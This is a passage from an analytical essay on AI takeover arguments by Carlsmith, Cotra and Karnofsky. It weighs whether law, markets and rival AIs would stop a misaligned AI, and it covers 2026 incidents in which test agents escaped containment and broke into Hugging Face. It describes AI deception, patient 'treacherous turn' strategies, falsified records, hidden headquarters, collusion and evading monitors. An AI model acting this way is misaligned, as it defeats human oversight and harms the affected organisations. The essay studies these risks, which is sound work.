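Multiplication is correct as long as each probability fully takes account of the steps before it. The difficulty is that people often don't adjust enough. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the dangerous kind, premises 3, 4 and 5 are each true with probability 0.9, and in the safe kind each is true with probability 0.1. Before learning anything, you would give each premise 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.125. The correct answer is

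(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365,

nearly three times as much. If premises 3 and 4 turned out to be true, you would almost certainly be in the dangerous kind of world, and should then give premise 5 a probability of about 0.89.

The main question is how closely the premises of Carlsmith's argument are connected. A trillion dollars of damage would make premise 5 more likely in one respect, because it would show that the AIs were dangerous and that earlier safeguards had failed. But it would also frighten governments into acting, which lowers the probability. Soares assumes that the first effect is much stronger. Carlsmith found this partly persuasive and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to allow for a closer connection with premise 4.

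Looking at premise 5 alone can be misleading. The anonymous engineer gave it 90 per cent, which makes this reviewer look like a pessimist, but gave premise 4 only 10 per cent, apparently expecting people either to prevent serious failures or to lose completely. Multiplied together, the two come to 9 per cent, against Carlsmith's 26.

### Where the 40 per cent comes from

Carlsmith explains his credence in premise 5 in a few sentences. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and the complete disempowerment of humanity would be vastly worse. He doesn't think that such damage must lead to disempowerment, especially if AI improves slowly. But a world that had suffered that much damage would already be in serious trouble, and he isn't confident that it would recover.

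Carlsmith's earlier discussion supports a probability that isn't close to zero or one, but it doesn't show why 40 per cent is better than 20 or 70. He lists things that would help or hinder an AI but doesn't estimate how often banks would detect its accounts, how much computing power it could steal, or how strong the defenders' AIs would be. He calls his numbers unstable and says that his central estimate for the whole argument varies between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

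People who read the same discussion also gave very different numbers. Among the reviewers, Thorstad gave premise 5 half a per cent, Tarsney gave it 50, and Kokotajlo, like Soares, gave it 95. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got a total of 3 per cent from the six premises, mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies, and later thought that 4 was closer. The 40 per cent is therefore a judgement that the discussion informs but doesn't establish. It is still useful, because critics can see which premise they reject and how much that changes the total.

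The rise to over 10 per cent in 2022 is hard to explain by this step alone. If the other credences stayed the same, premise 5 would have to be about 78 per cent for the total to reach 10 per cent. Even certainty about premise 1 would raise the original total to only about 8 per cent, so Carlsmith probably raised his credence in several premises.

In a later post, Carlsmith wrote that people arguing for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs facing an AI that isn't yet powerful enough to be sure of winning, and that his report had somewhat the same fault. Strong checks can deter such an AI as well as defeat it. In essays from 2025, he discusses a period in which AIs can help greatly with safety research but people can still prevent them from taking over. This gives external checks a more hopeful role than they had in the report, because they only need to last long enough for people to find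 a better solution.

### How far Carlsmith argues that the checks fail

Carlsmith argues that law may fail before release because developers wouldn't bear all the harm from a disaster, governments struggle to coordinate, and some companies will be less responsible than others. He also counts law as a reason to lower his probabilities for premises 3 and 4. His argument that law may fail after release is thinner. He notes that an AI could hide from investigators, lobby against regulation or make its removal too damaging, but he says little about what courts and police could do once they knew about the AI.

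On markets, he argues that useful systems will be hard to resist and that competition may encourage haste, but he admits that other industries have avoided this. He recognises that an escaped AI would need money and computing power, but mostly assumes, without saying so, that enough suppliers would serve it.

His argument about rival AIs is the most developed of the three. He says competition between misaligned AIs wouldn't protect people who could no longer compete with any of them, even if no AI had a huge lead and the AIs didn't all cooperate. The argument depends on alignment remaining unsolved, or too impractical to use, until humans have lost their other advantages. He argues that this could happen but doesn't estimate how long those advantages would last.

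Carlsmith argues for each of the three failures instead of assuming that a capable AI would gain power. But his argument shows only that the checks might fail, and his estimate of how often they would is his own judgement.

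## Cotra: checks set aside by stated assumptions

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra asks what would happen if AI companies took only basic and obvious precautions, and concludes that a takeover would then be more likely than not. Unlike Carlsmith, she deliberately does not estimate how likely people are to stop a misaligned AI.

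### The three assumptions

Her conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- *Racing forward.* AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before their models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- *Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.* In this kind of training, a model practises many sorts of work and gets rewards based largely on what people think of the results. Cotra assumes that with larger models and harder tasks, the method eventually produces AI that can do frontier research by itself.
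- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but aren't especially alert to the threat of a takeover.

Cotra finds the assumption about training plausible but doesn't defend it. She makes the other two assumptions "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. In her experience, conversations about takeover soon turn to how people would respond to warning signs, a topic she is "deliberately setting aside".

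Her conclusion therefore depends on her assumptions. In a comment under *Without specific countermeasures*, she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25 per cent. If takeover had a 60 per cent chance under her assumptions, and takeover counts as doom, that estimate would imply at most about a 42 per cent chance that the assumptions are all true.

She presents the argument as a story about a company called Magma and its model, Alex. Several features of the story remove possible checks:

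- Magma is the only developer whose AI plays a part.
- Alex is a single model that can do any kind of research, so no specialised models share the work.
- AI hasn't yet changed the world much, so nobody has spent years building defences with the help of slightly weaker systems.
- Alex could kill, enslave or subdue all of humanity if it were inclined to. This follows from the racing forward assumption.

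Cotra also simplifies in the other direction by assuming that Magma can easily shut Alex down while it is still in the laboratory. She says that leaving out an early escape makes the story less dangerous than reality.

Cotra considers this exact story very unlikely. She expects slower progress, more specialised models, and years of further training for systems already in use. But she thinks a more realistic story would lead to the same broad conclusion unless it changed one of her three assumptions.

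### From the laboratory to deployment

Magma first trains Alex to predict text and images, then to imitate people working at computers, and then to earn rewards on difficult tasks. Alex becomes good at planning and learns a lot about its own situation. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marking.

Good behaviour leads to reward in the laboratory because people control the rewards, but people make mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding what it knew about the solar system than for telling the truth. A model that is honest except when deception would increase its reward will therefore get more reward than one that is always honest. She calls this strategy "playing the training game".

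Magma could use more careful judges or set traps in which Alex seems to have a chance to cheat. Cotra expects this to improve Alex's behaviour, because Alex often won't know whether an opportunity is real. But as Alex learns things no human knows, it will find some opportunities that it can be confident nobody staged, such as a security flaw that only it understands.

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet and puts them to work on research. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more of them, and improve their own software, so they soon become more numerous and more capable. Magma's researchers can follow this work about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a speeded-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for rough signs of success, such as rising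 profits. People lose much of their control at this stage, even though Alex hasn't rebelled.

Eventually Alex can expect more reward from taking over than from obeying. It might seize the data centre that records its rewards, take the people who enter them hostage, or show Magma false records of what it is doing. Cotra thinks an AI with some other goal would probably rebel too, since people could otherwise retrain it or switch it off. She considers the objection that few humans are psychopaths, so perhaps few AIs would be. She answers that people under the near-absolute control of a group with different values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel.

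Cotra mentions humans trying to recapture the data centre or free the hostages, but doesn't say who they are or why they fail. She doesn't need to, because she assumes Alex could defeat everyone. That assumption covers the final fight better than the period before it, when Alex is still gaining strength. In that period the copies are already making financial transactions and ordering DNA and chemicals, and nobody in the story checks the orders. This gap would be larger if Alex had escaped, but it is acting for Magma, an established company, so a bank or a chemical supplier would have no obvious reason to refuse.

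### Why punishment may select for patience

If Alex tries to take control too early and Magma catches it, Magma's simplest response is to give that behaviour a large negative reward, search the records for anything similar, and train against that too. Cotra expects this to remove most of the bad behaviour Magma can detect. But Alex may learn to avoid only what people could later discover and punish, which would not include a quick, successful coup. In that case, training would have taught Alex to wait until a coup could succeed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

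A calculation shows what punishment might achieve. Suppose 50 per cent of the models that training could produce are honest, 40 per cent grab power at the first opportunity, and 10 per cent wait until they are sure to win. Magma catches and removes 90 per cent of the impatient models and none of the patient ones. Of the models left, about 78 per cent are honest, 16 per cent are patient and 6 per cent are impatient. Magma is much safer than before, but most of the remaining danger comes from the patient models, which its tests can't catch.

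Honest models outnumber patient ones by five to one, as they did at the start. To reverse that ratio, Cotra needs her earlier claim that honesty earns less reward. If each round of training cut the number of honest models by 5 per cent relative to patient ones, patient models would be more than twice as common as honest ones after 50 rounds. Real training adjusts one model instead of selecting from many, but the same point applies. Selection for patience is a serious worry if evaluators regularly reward deception by mistake, but much less so if they rarely do.

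The AI also has to care about the long run. One commenter thought companies would mostly train for quick results, which would make Alex short-sighted by default. Cotra had told another commenter that if Magma corrects past rewards whenever it finds a fault, training favours models that care how people will judge their actions much later.

Magma could instead stop using Alex altogether. Cotra says in a note that this might be extremely costly, because unless Magma had a very large lead, another company would probably deploy a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one. This reasonably explains how competition could make a company less willing to stop, but it explains little about what a government would do if it learned that a company's AI had attempted a coup.

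### Regulators, competitors and other AIs in the text

No regulator, court or police force acts in the story, though Magma doesn't want Alex to break the law and may punish it in training for suggesting illegal plans. Governments appear mainly as possible competitors. Cotra thinks that if enormously powerful AI is possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. She thinks people around the world might agree to be more careful, but expects this to take a lot of preparation.

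In the appendices, Cotra suggests that people could use AIs too weak to take over to help work out strong international bans on more powerful ones. She also proposes training several kinds of model and setting them against one another as checks and balances. For example, one model might predict what security cameras in data centres will show, while another is rewarded for exposing other AIs' takeover plans. These models would in effect be rival AIs, but she lists them among measures beyond the basic precautions she assumes, so they are not in Alex's story.

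Customers want a product that doesn't insult them or delete their code, so market pressure makes companies work hard to remove such faults. Cotra worries that a company can start selling its model once it has fixed the faults people notice, and that competition then discourages it from spending another year looking for the others.

Customer demand is a check on visible faults. It would also be a check on takeover if making an AI behave well required making it trustworthy. Many products are like this. An airline that wants aircraft to be reliable in ordinary weather has to buy well-built ones, and those usually cope better with storms. Cotra argues that the connection fails for Alex, because an AI waiting for a chance to take over behaves as well as an honest one. Buyers and insurers could ask for something other than a good record, such as strict limits on what the AI can access. She doesn't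 discuss whether they would, and the naive safety effort assumption excludes most of what they might ask for.

### Counting the copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, because even if they were only as capable as skilled people, there could be enough of them to win.

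His estimate starts from an earlier report by Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need. He supposes that it arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 320 million years. That is enough to run around 300 million copies for a year, about 6 per cent as many as the world's five billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they had.

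The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be only about 32 million copies. But Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an estimate of similar scale in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though he says the physical world may slow them down. Where it doesn't, each million copies would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

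*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers within a year, or that they would be useful outside certain industries. It still finds the conclusion plausible and doesn't think the conclusion depends on such large numbers. If the objection is right, the AIs would spread more slowly, since companies won't pay to run copies they can't use.

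Karnofsky's count of AIs supports the claim that they could overthrow humanity if they acted together, but not that they would. He asks readers to suppose that the AIs coordinate, and leaves the question of why they would to later posts.

#### A place to hide

Karnofsky argues that the AIs would look for a "headquarters" where nobody could switch the computers off. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or keep using a company's own machines while faking records of useful work. Humans would officially own the headquarters, so the authorities would have trouble finding it. Cloud companies generally don't meet their customers in person, and an AI could sign a contract and pay by itself. Here Karnofsky does give a reason why suppliers might not refuse to deal with an AI, which is that they wouldn't know it was one.

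His own figures suggest a limit to this. A single A100, a leading AI chip when he wrote, does about 1.5 × 10^14 calculations per second, enough to run one or two copies. A hidden group with 10,000 of these chips could run about 15,000 copies, as many workers as a large company has. Hiding 30 million copies, a tenth of his total, would take about 20 million chips. At 400 watts each, they would draw 8 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, but that many copies would still be hard to hide. The hidden AIs would probably need something besides numbers, such as a new weapon or help from AIs that people were openly using.

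Karnofsky also thinks a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs might be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI would find plenty of unused computing power and little competition for it. Carl Shulman compares this to dry tinder waiting for a spark. Restricting the use of AI could therefore leave more computing power for an escaped system to take, unless someone also controlled access to the computers.

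### Putting the checks back

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), Karnofsky presents Cotra's argument in simpler terms and keeps the assumption that nobody takes special precautions. He adds that developers can select for patience without retraining. If they withdraw only the AIs they catch stealing, the AIs that are better at avoiding detection stay in use.

His other posts from 2022 relax Cotra's assumptions more directly. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Magma takes the danger seriously and has six months to two years to set up safety measures before anyone else is likely to deploy such a powerful system. This drops the naive safety effort assumption and brings in other developers. They are mainly a source of danger, since less cautious companies might release a misaligned AI while Magma is still testing its own.

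Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, also relaxes the assumption about racing. He wants Magma to consider agreements with other companies that would reduce the pressure to hurry, and to publish evidence about whether misaligned AI is a real danger. He also imagines a monitoring body called IAIA, which might be a nonprofit that inspects companies with their permission or might have legal backing. He calls IAIA more speculative than Magma because nothing like it existed. In these posts, Karnofsky treats law as something people still have to build and doesn't claim that it must fail.

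### Do rival developers add a fourth assumption?

Cotra says that a more realistic story would change her conclusion only if it changed one of her three assumptions. Whether this is true of a story with rival developers depends on the rivals. If they are more careful than Magma and can use an aligned AI to defend people, the naive safety effort assumption no longer holds for every developer, so her claim is still true.

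But all three assumptions would hold if five companies raced ahead, used the same training method and took only basic precautions. The result would be five misaligned AIs, and perhaps none could take over alone because the other four would block it. A takeover would then require the AIs to cooperate or one of them to overcome the rest, and the three assumptions don't guarantee either.

Cotra could reply that racing forward continues until the models can defeat all of humanity and any AIs on its side. Her claim would then hold, but it would rest on a much stronger assumption. Five evenly matched AIs might never have that much power individually, however long the companies raced, and might have it collectively only if they were willing to cooperate.

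Suppose Alex can do the work of 300 million people, and two rival AIs can each do the work of 200 million. Karnofsky says the important comparison is between the total strength of the AIs and that of humans, which would put the equivalent of 700 million workers on the AIs' side. If both rivals oppose Alex instead, it faces the equivalent of 400 million workers as well as humanity. The AIs' total strength is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on which side the rivals choose.

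Karnofsky gives two reasons to expect AIs to side against humans. Similar training might give them similar aims, such as getting digital records of human approval. Or AIs with different aims might agree to divide the world among themselves, as Yudkowsky expects. Karnofsky says counting on AIs to balance one another would make him "very nervous". The first reason is weaker than it looks, because two AIs that each want approval for themselves want different things, just as two companies that each want profits do. People could reward one AI for exposing the other. The second reason has the same gaps as Yudkowsky's argument.

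Carl Shulman added another reason in a comment under *Without specific countermeasures*. An AI that cares about its final recorded reward might worry that if other AIs take over without its help, they will later lower that reward as punishment. It would then have a reason to join a takeover it expected to succeed. But it would have a similar reason to help people if it expected them to win, so the outcome would depend heavily on what each AI believed about the others.

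Cotra thinks her argument carries over to more realistic stories. In a note, she says the most important possible exception is the presence of other models almost as intelligent as Alex, which might supervise it better than humans could. She doubts that anyone could easily turn this into a workable plan, or that there would be enough time to try. But she is discussing supervision during training and doesn't ask whether the same models would oppose Alex after its release, so the absence of effective opposition from other AIs is best understood as a fourth assumption.

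### Verdict on law, markets and rival AIs

Cotra explicitly assumes that law doesn't stop companies from building Alex, and briefly gives reasons to fear that this will prove true. She also assumes that Alex could defeat everyone after its release, which covers the police and the army in an open fight. She implicitly assumes that no authority investigates or intervenes while Alex is still gaining strength.

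Cotra argues that customers will catch only the faults they can see and that competition will encourage haste. She implicitly assumes that Magma's suppliers and banks keep serving the company after Alex's release, which is believable because Alex works under Magma's name. Karnofsky briefly argues that an AI working in secret could also rent what it needed.

Cotra assumes there are no rival AIs, stating that she is describing one company and one model in a world that AI hasn't yet changed. Karnofsky first assumes that AIs would cooperate against humans and later gives short arguments that they might. Cotra is open about the step from capability to power, because she says she is assuming an AI able to defeat humanity. Her claim that the scenario's realism matters only if it affects the three assumptions is easier to criticize, since adding rival AIs could prevent the takeover while leaving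 all three in place.

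## Whether early failures bring correction

Cotra set aside the question of how people would respond to warning signs, but whether law and markets can stop a misaligned AI depends heavily on the answer. Both mostly act after something has gone wrong, so they would have a chance to correct the problem if misaligned AIs failed visibly while still weak, but not if the first serious failure were irreversible.

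Carlsmith uses the term *warning shots* for visible misaligned power-seeking by systems still weak enough to stop. His examples include lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorised access to resources. He thinks we will plausibly see some, because weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when someone will catch them. He would like warning shots to come early, since that leaves more time to understand them.

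### The optimistic case

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, made the optimistic argument, which Carlsmith quotes in a footnote. Garfinkel argued that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic". Developers presumably wouldn't keep developing systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways, and they would have time to work on solutions. He added that there were no examples so far.

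Carlsmith accepts much of this. He describes *corrective feedback loops*, in which a frightening incident leads to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and these change the conditions under which companies build the next system. A bad enough failure might even lead to worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible before.

He also gives historical examples of restraint. Accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. People have avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons, and armies seem to have used chemical weapons less in the Second World War than in the First.

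Nuclear power is probably the closest of these to AI, because a lot of money was at stake and the restraint followed visible failures. But Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good, so it is evidence that societies react strongly to accidents, but weaker evidence that they react sensibly. Cloning is a weaker parallel because a country that refused to clone people didn't fall behind its rivals economically or militarily, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might.

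### Carlsmith's three replies

Carlsmith first replies to Garfinkel that recognising a problem is different from solving it. More researchers may work on alignment after a warning shot and still not find an answer. Developers may also correct a system's behaviour without correcting its objectives, and so teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Cotra worried that this kind of correction would select for patience.

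His second reply is that more capable systems will probably produce fewer warning shots, whether or not they are any safer, because they can better predict which attempts would fail. People might then conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers the even worse possibility that once an AI understands why power is useful, it may need only slightly more understanding to see why it should avoid getting caught. The period of open misbehaviour could then be very short, or never happen, even if AI in general improved slowly.

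The third reply is that some developers will continue despite early failures. They may think the risk is smaller than others do, or accept it for profit or an advantage over competitors. Carlsmith can imagine a time when all reasonably cautious developers know that their systems sometimes seek power, and people use those systems anyway.

Carlsmith returns to his comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. He admits that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to attribute. Both differences support Garfinkel's argument, since a company can't easily deny responsibility for an attack that investigators have traced to its computers.

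### The incidents of 2026

The examples Garfinkel lacked now exist. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later legal complaint described in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

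Other developers had similar failures. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, also mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

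OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attack fits two of Carlsmith's examples of warning shots, breaking out of a contained environment and getting unauthorised access. It also fits what he calls unintentional deployment, in which a system gains influence in the outside world before anyone decides to release it. If the agents were only trying to do well on a test, though, they were seeking access for a narrow and temporary purpose. The attack would then support the claim that power is useful for many goals, but it would be much weaker evidence that today's systems seek lasting power.

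The developers did not always notice promptly. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, and the complaint says OpenAI made only 27 of these cases public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

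### The responses

The table lists the main responses up to early December 2026, together with a state law due to take effect in January.

| Date | Response | Kind of check | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Firm's own decision | No |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training | Firm's own decision | No |
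| September | California investigates OpenAI and serves a subpoena | Law | Yes, OpenAI has a duty to answer |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days | Firm's own decision | No |
| 28 September | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Firm's own decision | No |
| 29 September | Six technology executives sign an accord with President Trump | Voluntary promise | No |
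| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an investigation of AI companies | Law | No order yet |
| October | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information | Law | The AI Act is binding, but there is no finding yet |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Law | Only if the court rules against OpenAI |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Law | Yes |

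#### What the companies chose to do

The companies' own decisions had the quickest effect. OpenAI's second pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, the company patched software, restricted network access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October.

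The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is close to what Garfinkel predicted, since a developer saw a product misbehave and held it back before customers could use it.

But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would be good enough to start again. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this.

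Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change wrote into company policy the competitive pressure that Carlsmith's third reply describes, several months before the incidents became public. Anthropic did pause some training in the summer, so a company may be careful even without having promised to be. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back much less than one that lasts until somebody solves alignment.

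#### Law written before the incidents

The legal responses furthest along use laws that existed before the July attack. California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. It is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

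If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. They could be much higher if it counted each person OpenAI had misled, but a large company might still pay them easily. The court order matters more, because it would take the decision about safeguards away from OpenAI.

No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the state was singling the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This defence also describes the situation Carlsmith expected, in which all the leading developers know about the problem and carry on.

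The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even subpoenas had limited effect in their first two months. Regulators can't use the law to correct failures they don't know about, and most of the evidence is on the developers' computers.

The European Union can impose larger penalties. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Officially, it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

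The Act may be hard to apply to these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, since it contains exemptions for research. A Commission official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. If the courts reject that reading, the Act, which was designed for products on sale, might not cover a system that did damage before its release.

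The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, is also investigating, but its inquiry is less clearly a response to the July attack. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. New York's RAISE Act was also settled before the summer. Mondaq reported this in April 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

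#### New laws and the refusal to slow down

Congress has reacted with questions and draft bills. Republican Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless that testing continued after the behaviour came to light, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

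Public opinion favours action. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In the November elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity and water, not misalignment, but a town that refuses a data centre still limits the supply of computing power. This kind of correction may be as poorly targeted as the retreat from nuclear power.

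President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. He has encouraged "self-policing", and the accord he signed with the six executives in September relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. By early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on what a federal law should include, and a Democratic Congress would have to get its bills past a Republican president.

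The administration has also opposed state laws. A Republican bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that in February the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. In Congress, one version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring audits or incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and to make developers disclose, and submit to audits, when AI systems help build their successors.

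These delays matter more the faster AI improves. California sued about four months after the attack. In that time, AI capability, on whatever measure, would have grown by about a quarter if it doubled every year, and by 100% if it doubled every four months. Another House draft would freeze state AI laws for three years, during which capability would grow to 8 times its starting level at the slower rate and 512 times at the faster one. A response that suits the system that failed may therefore be useless against the systems in use when it takes effect.

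#### Markets

None of the responses in the table came from a customer, insurer or investor refusing to deal with a developer. OpenAI may have shelved its model partly to avoid losing business, since a product that exceeds its authority could harm customers. But outsiders can't easily separate that motive from concern for safety or fear of regulators.

The evidence of financial pull in the other direction is better. An August report found that the AI industry had brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the L.A. Times. That sum shows how much a developer stands to lose by stopping. It doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the July attack, because most of the money must have arrived before they could react. The same money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, but California sued anyway, which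 gives Garfinkel's view some support.

Some campaigners want the courts to restrain AI companies, which investors haven't done. A few days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups asked a court to halt further development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, which cites MediaPost. If they won, the court's order would be a far stronger check than any of the companies' pauses.

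### What a fall in incidents would prove

The events of 2026 support the first part of Garfinkel's argument. Systems too weak to resist their developers misbehaved in public, people identified them, and companies stopped some work and repaired some faults. These events also count somewhat against Carlsmith's worry that open misbehaviour might never appear. OpenAI said the models behind the July attack included one more capable than any it had released, so greater capability had not yet made such failures disappear.

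These cases don't show that people would catch an AI able to predict what its monitors would notice, because the only known failures are the ones somebody found. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may also have had little reason to hide for long, since an agent that wants the answers to this week's test loses little if its developers discover the break-in next week. An agent with plans for the next ten years could lose everything if it were discovered.

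Later published statistics could mislead because a drop in detected escape attempts can mean either fewer attempts or worse detection. Suppose AIs make 100 attempts to escape in one year and people detect 80 of them. The next year, people detect only 20. If they still catch 80 per cent, there were 25 attempts, and 5 went unnoticed. If there were again 100 attempts, the detection rate has fallen to 20 per cent and the number that went unnoticed has risen from 20 to 80.

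To tell these cases apart, developers need to measure how often their monitors miss something. OpenAI tried this during its September pause by having teams of agents attempt to break out. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This evidence is useful but limited, because there might be a route that takes more skill. METR and Redwood had already found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. An agent that tries to escape because its developers asked it to may also behave differently from one that decides for itself when to try.

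Better monitoring could still be enough for a long time. If it catches most attempts by systems that can't yet take over, people gain time to work on alignment. But Carlsmith points out that safer methods may be more expensive or make a system less capable, which researchers call an *alignment tax*. Careful developers would then fall behind careless ones unless all developers had to use the safer methods. Of the responses so far, only enforceable law could require that, and current laws were not designed to.

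### What each side would have expected

None of the four authors forecast the events of 2026 in detail, but their arguments imply different expectations.

Bostrom's story about the spread of AI starts much like 2026, with accidents and calls for regulation. In his story, AI systems then become more reliable, which discredits the warnings. That hasn't happened yet. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies were among those giving the warnings, and their newer models were still causing trouble. Bostrom would probably be more worried by several years without incidents than by another attack like the one in July.

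So far, voluntary pauses have been brief and have left the race intact, as Yudkowsky would have expected. He would also say that we can learn little about a superintelligence from success in containing these agents. The political reaction is harder to reconcile with his pessimism. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares want. But the proposal is a long way from passing, and an American law couldn't bind other countries.

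Carlsmith's account fits these events best because he expected both warning shots and an uneven response, though that is partly because he allowed for so many outcomes, from worldwide bans to developers carrying on as before. The incidents did far less damage than the trillion dollars in premise 4, so they are little direct evidence about premise 5, his estimate of whether people would lose control after a disaster on that scale.

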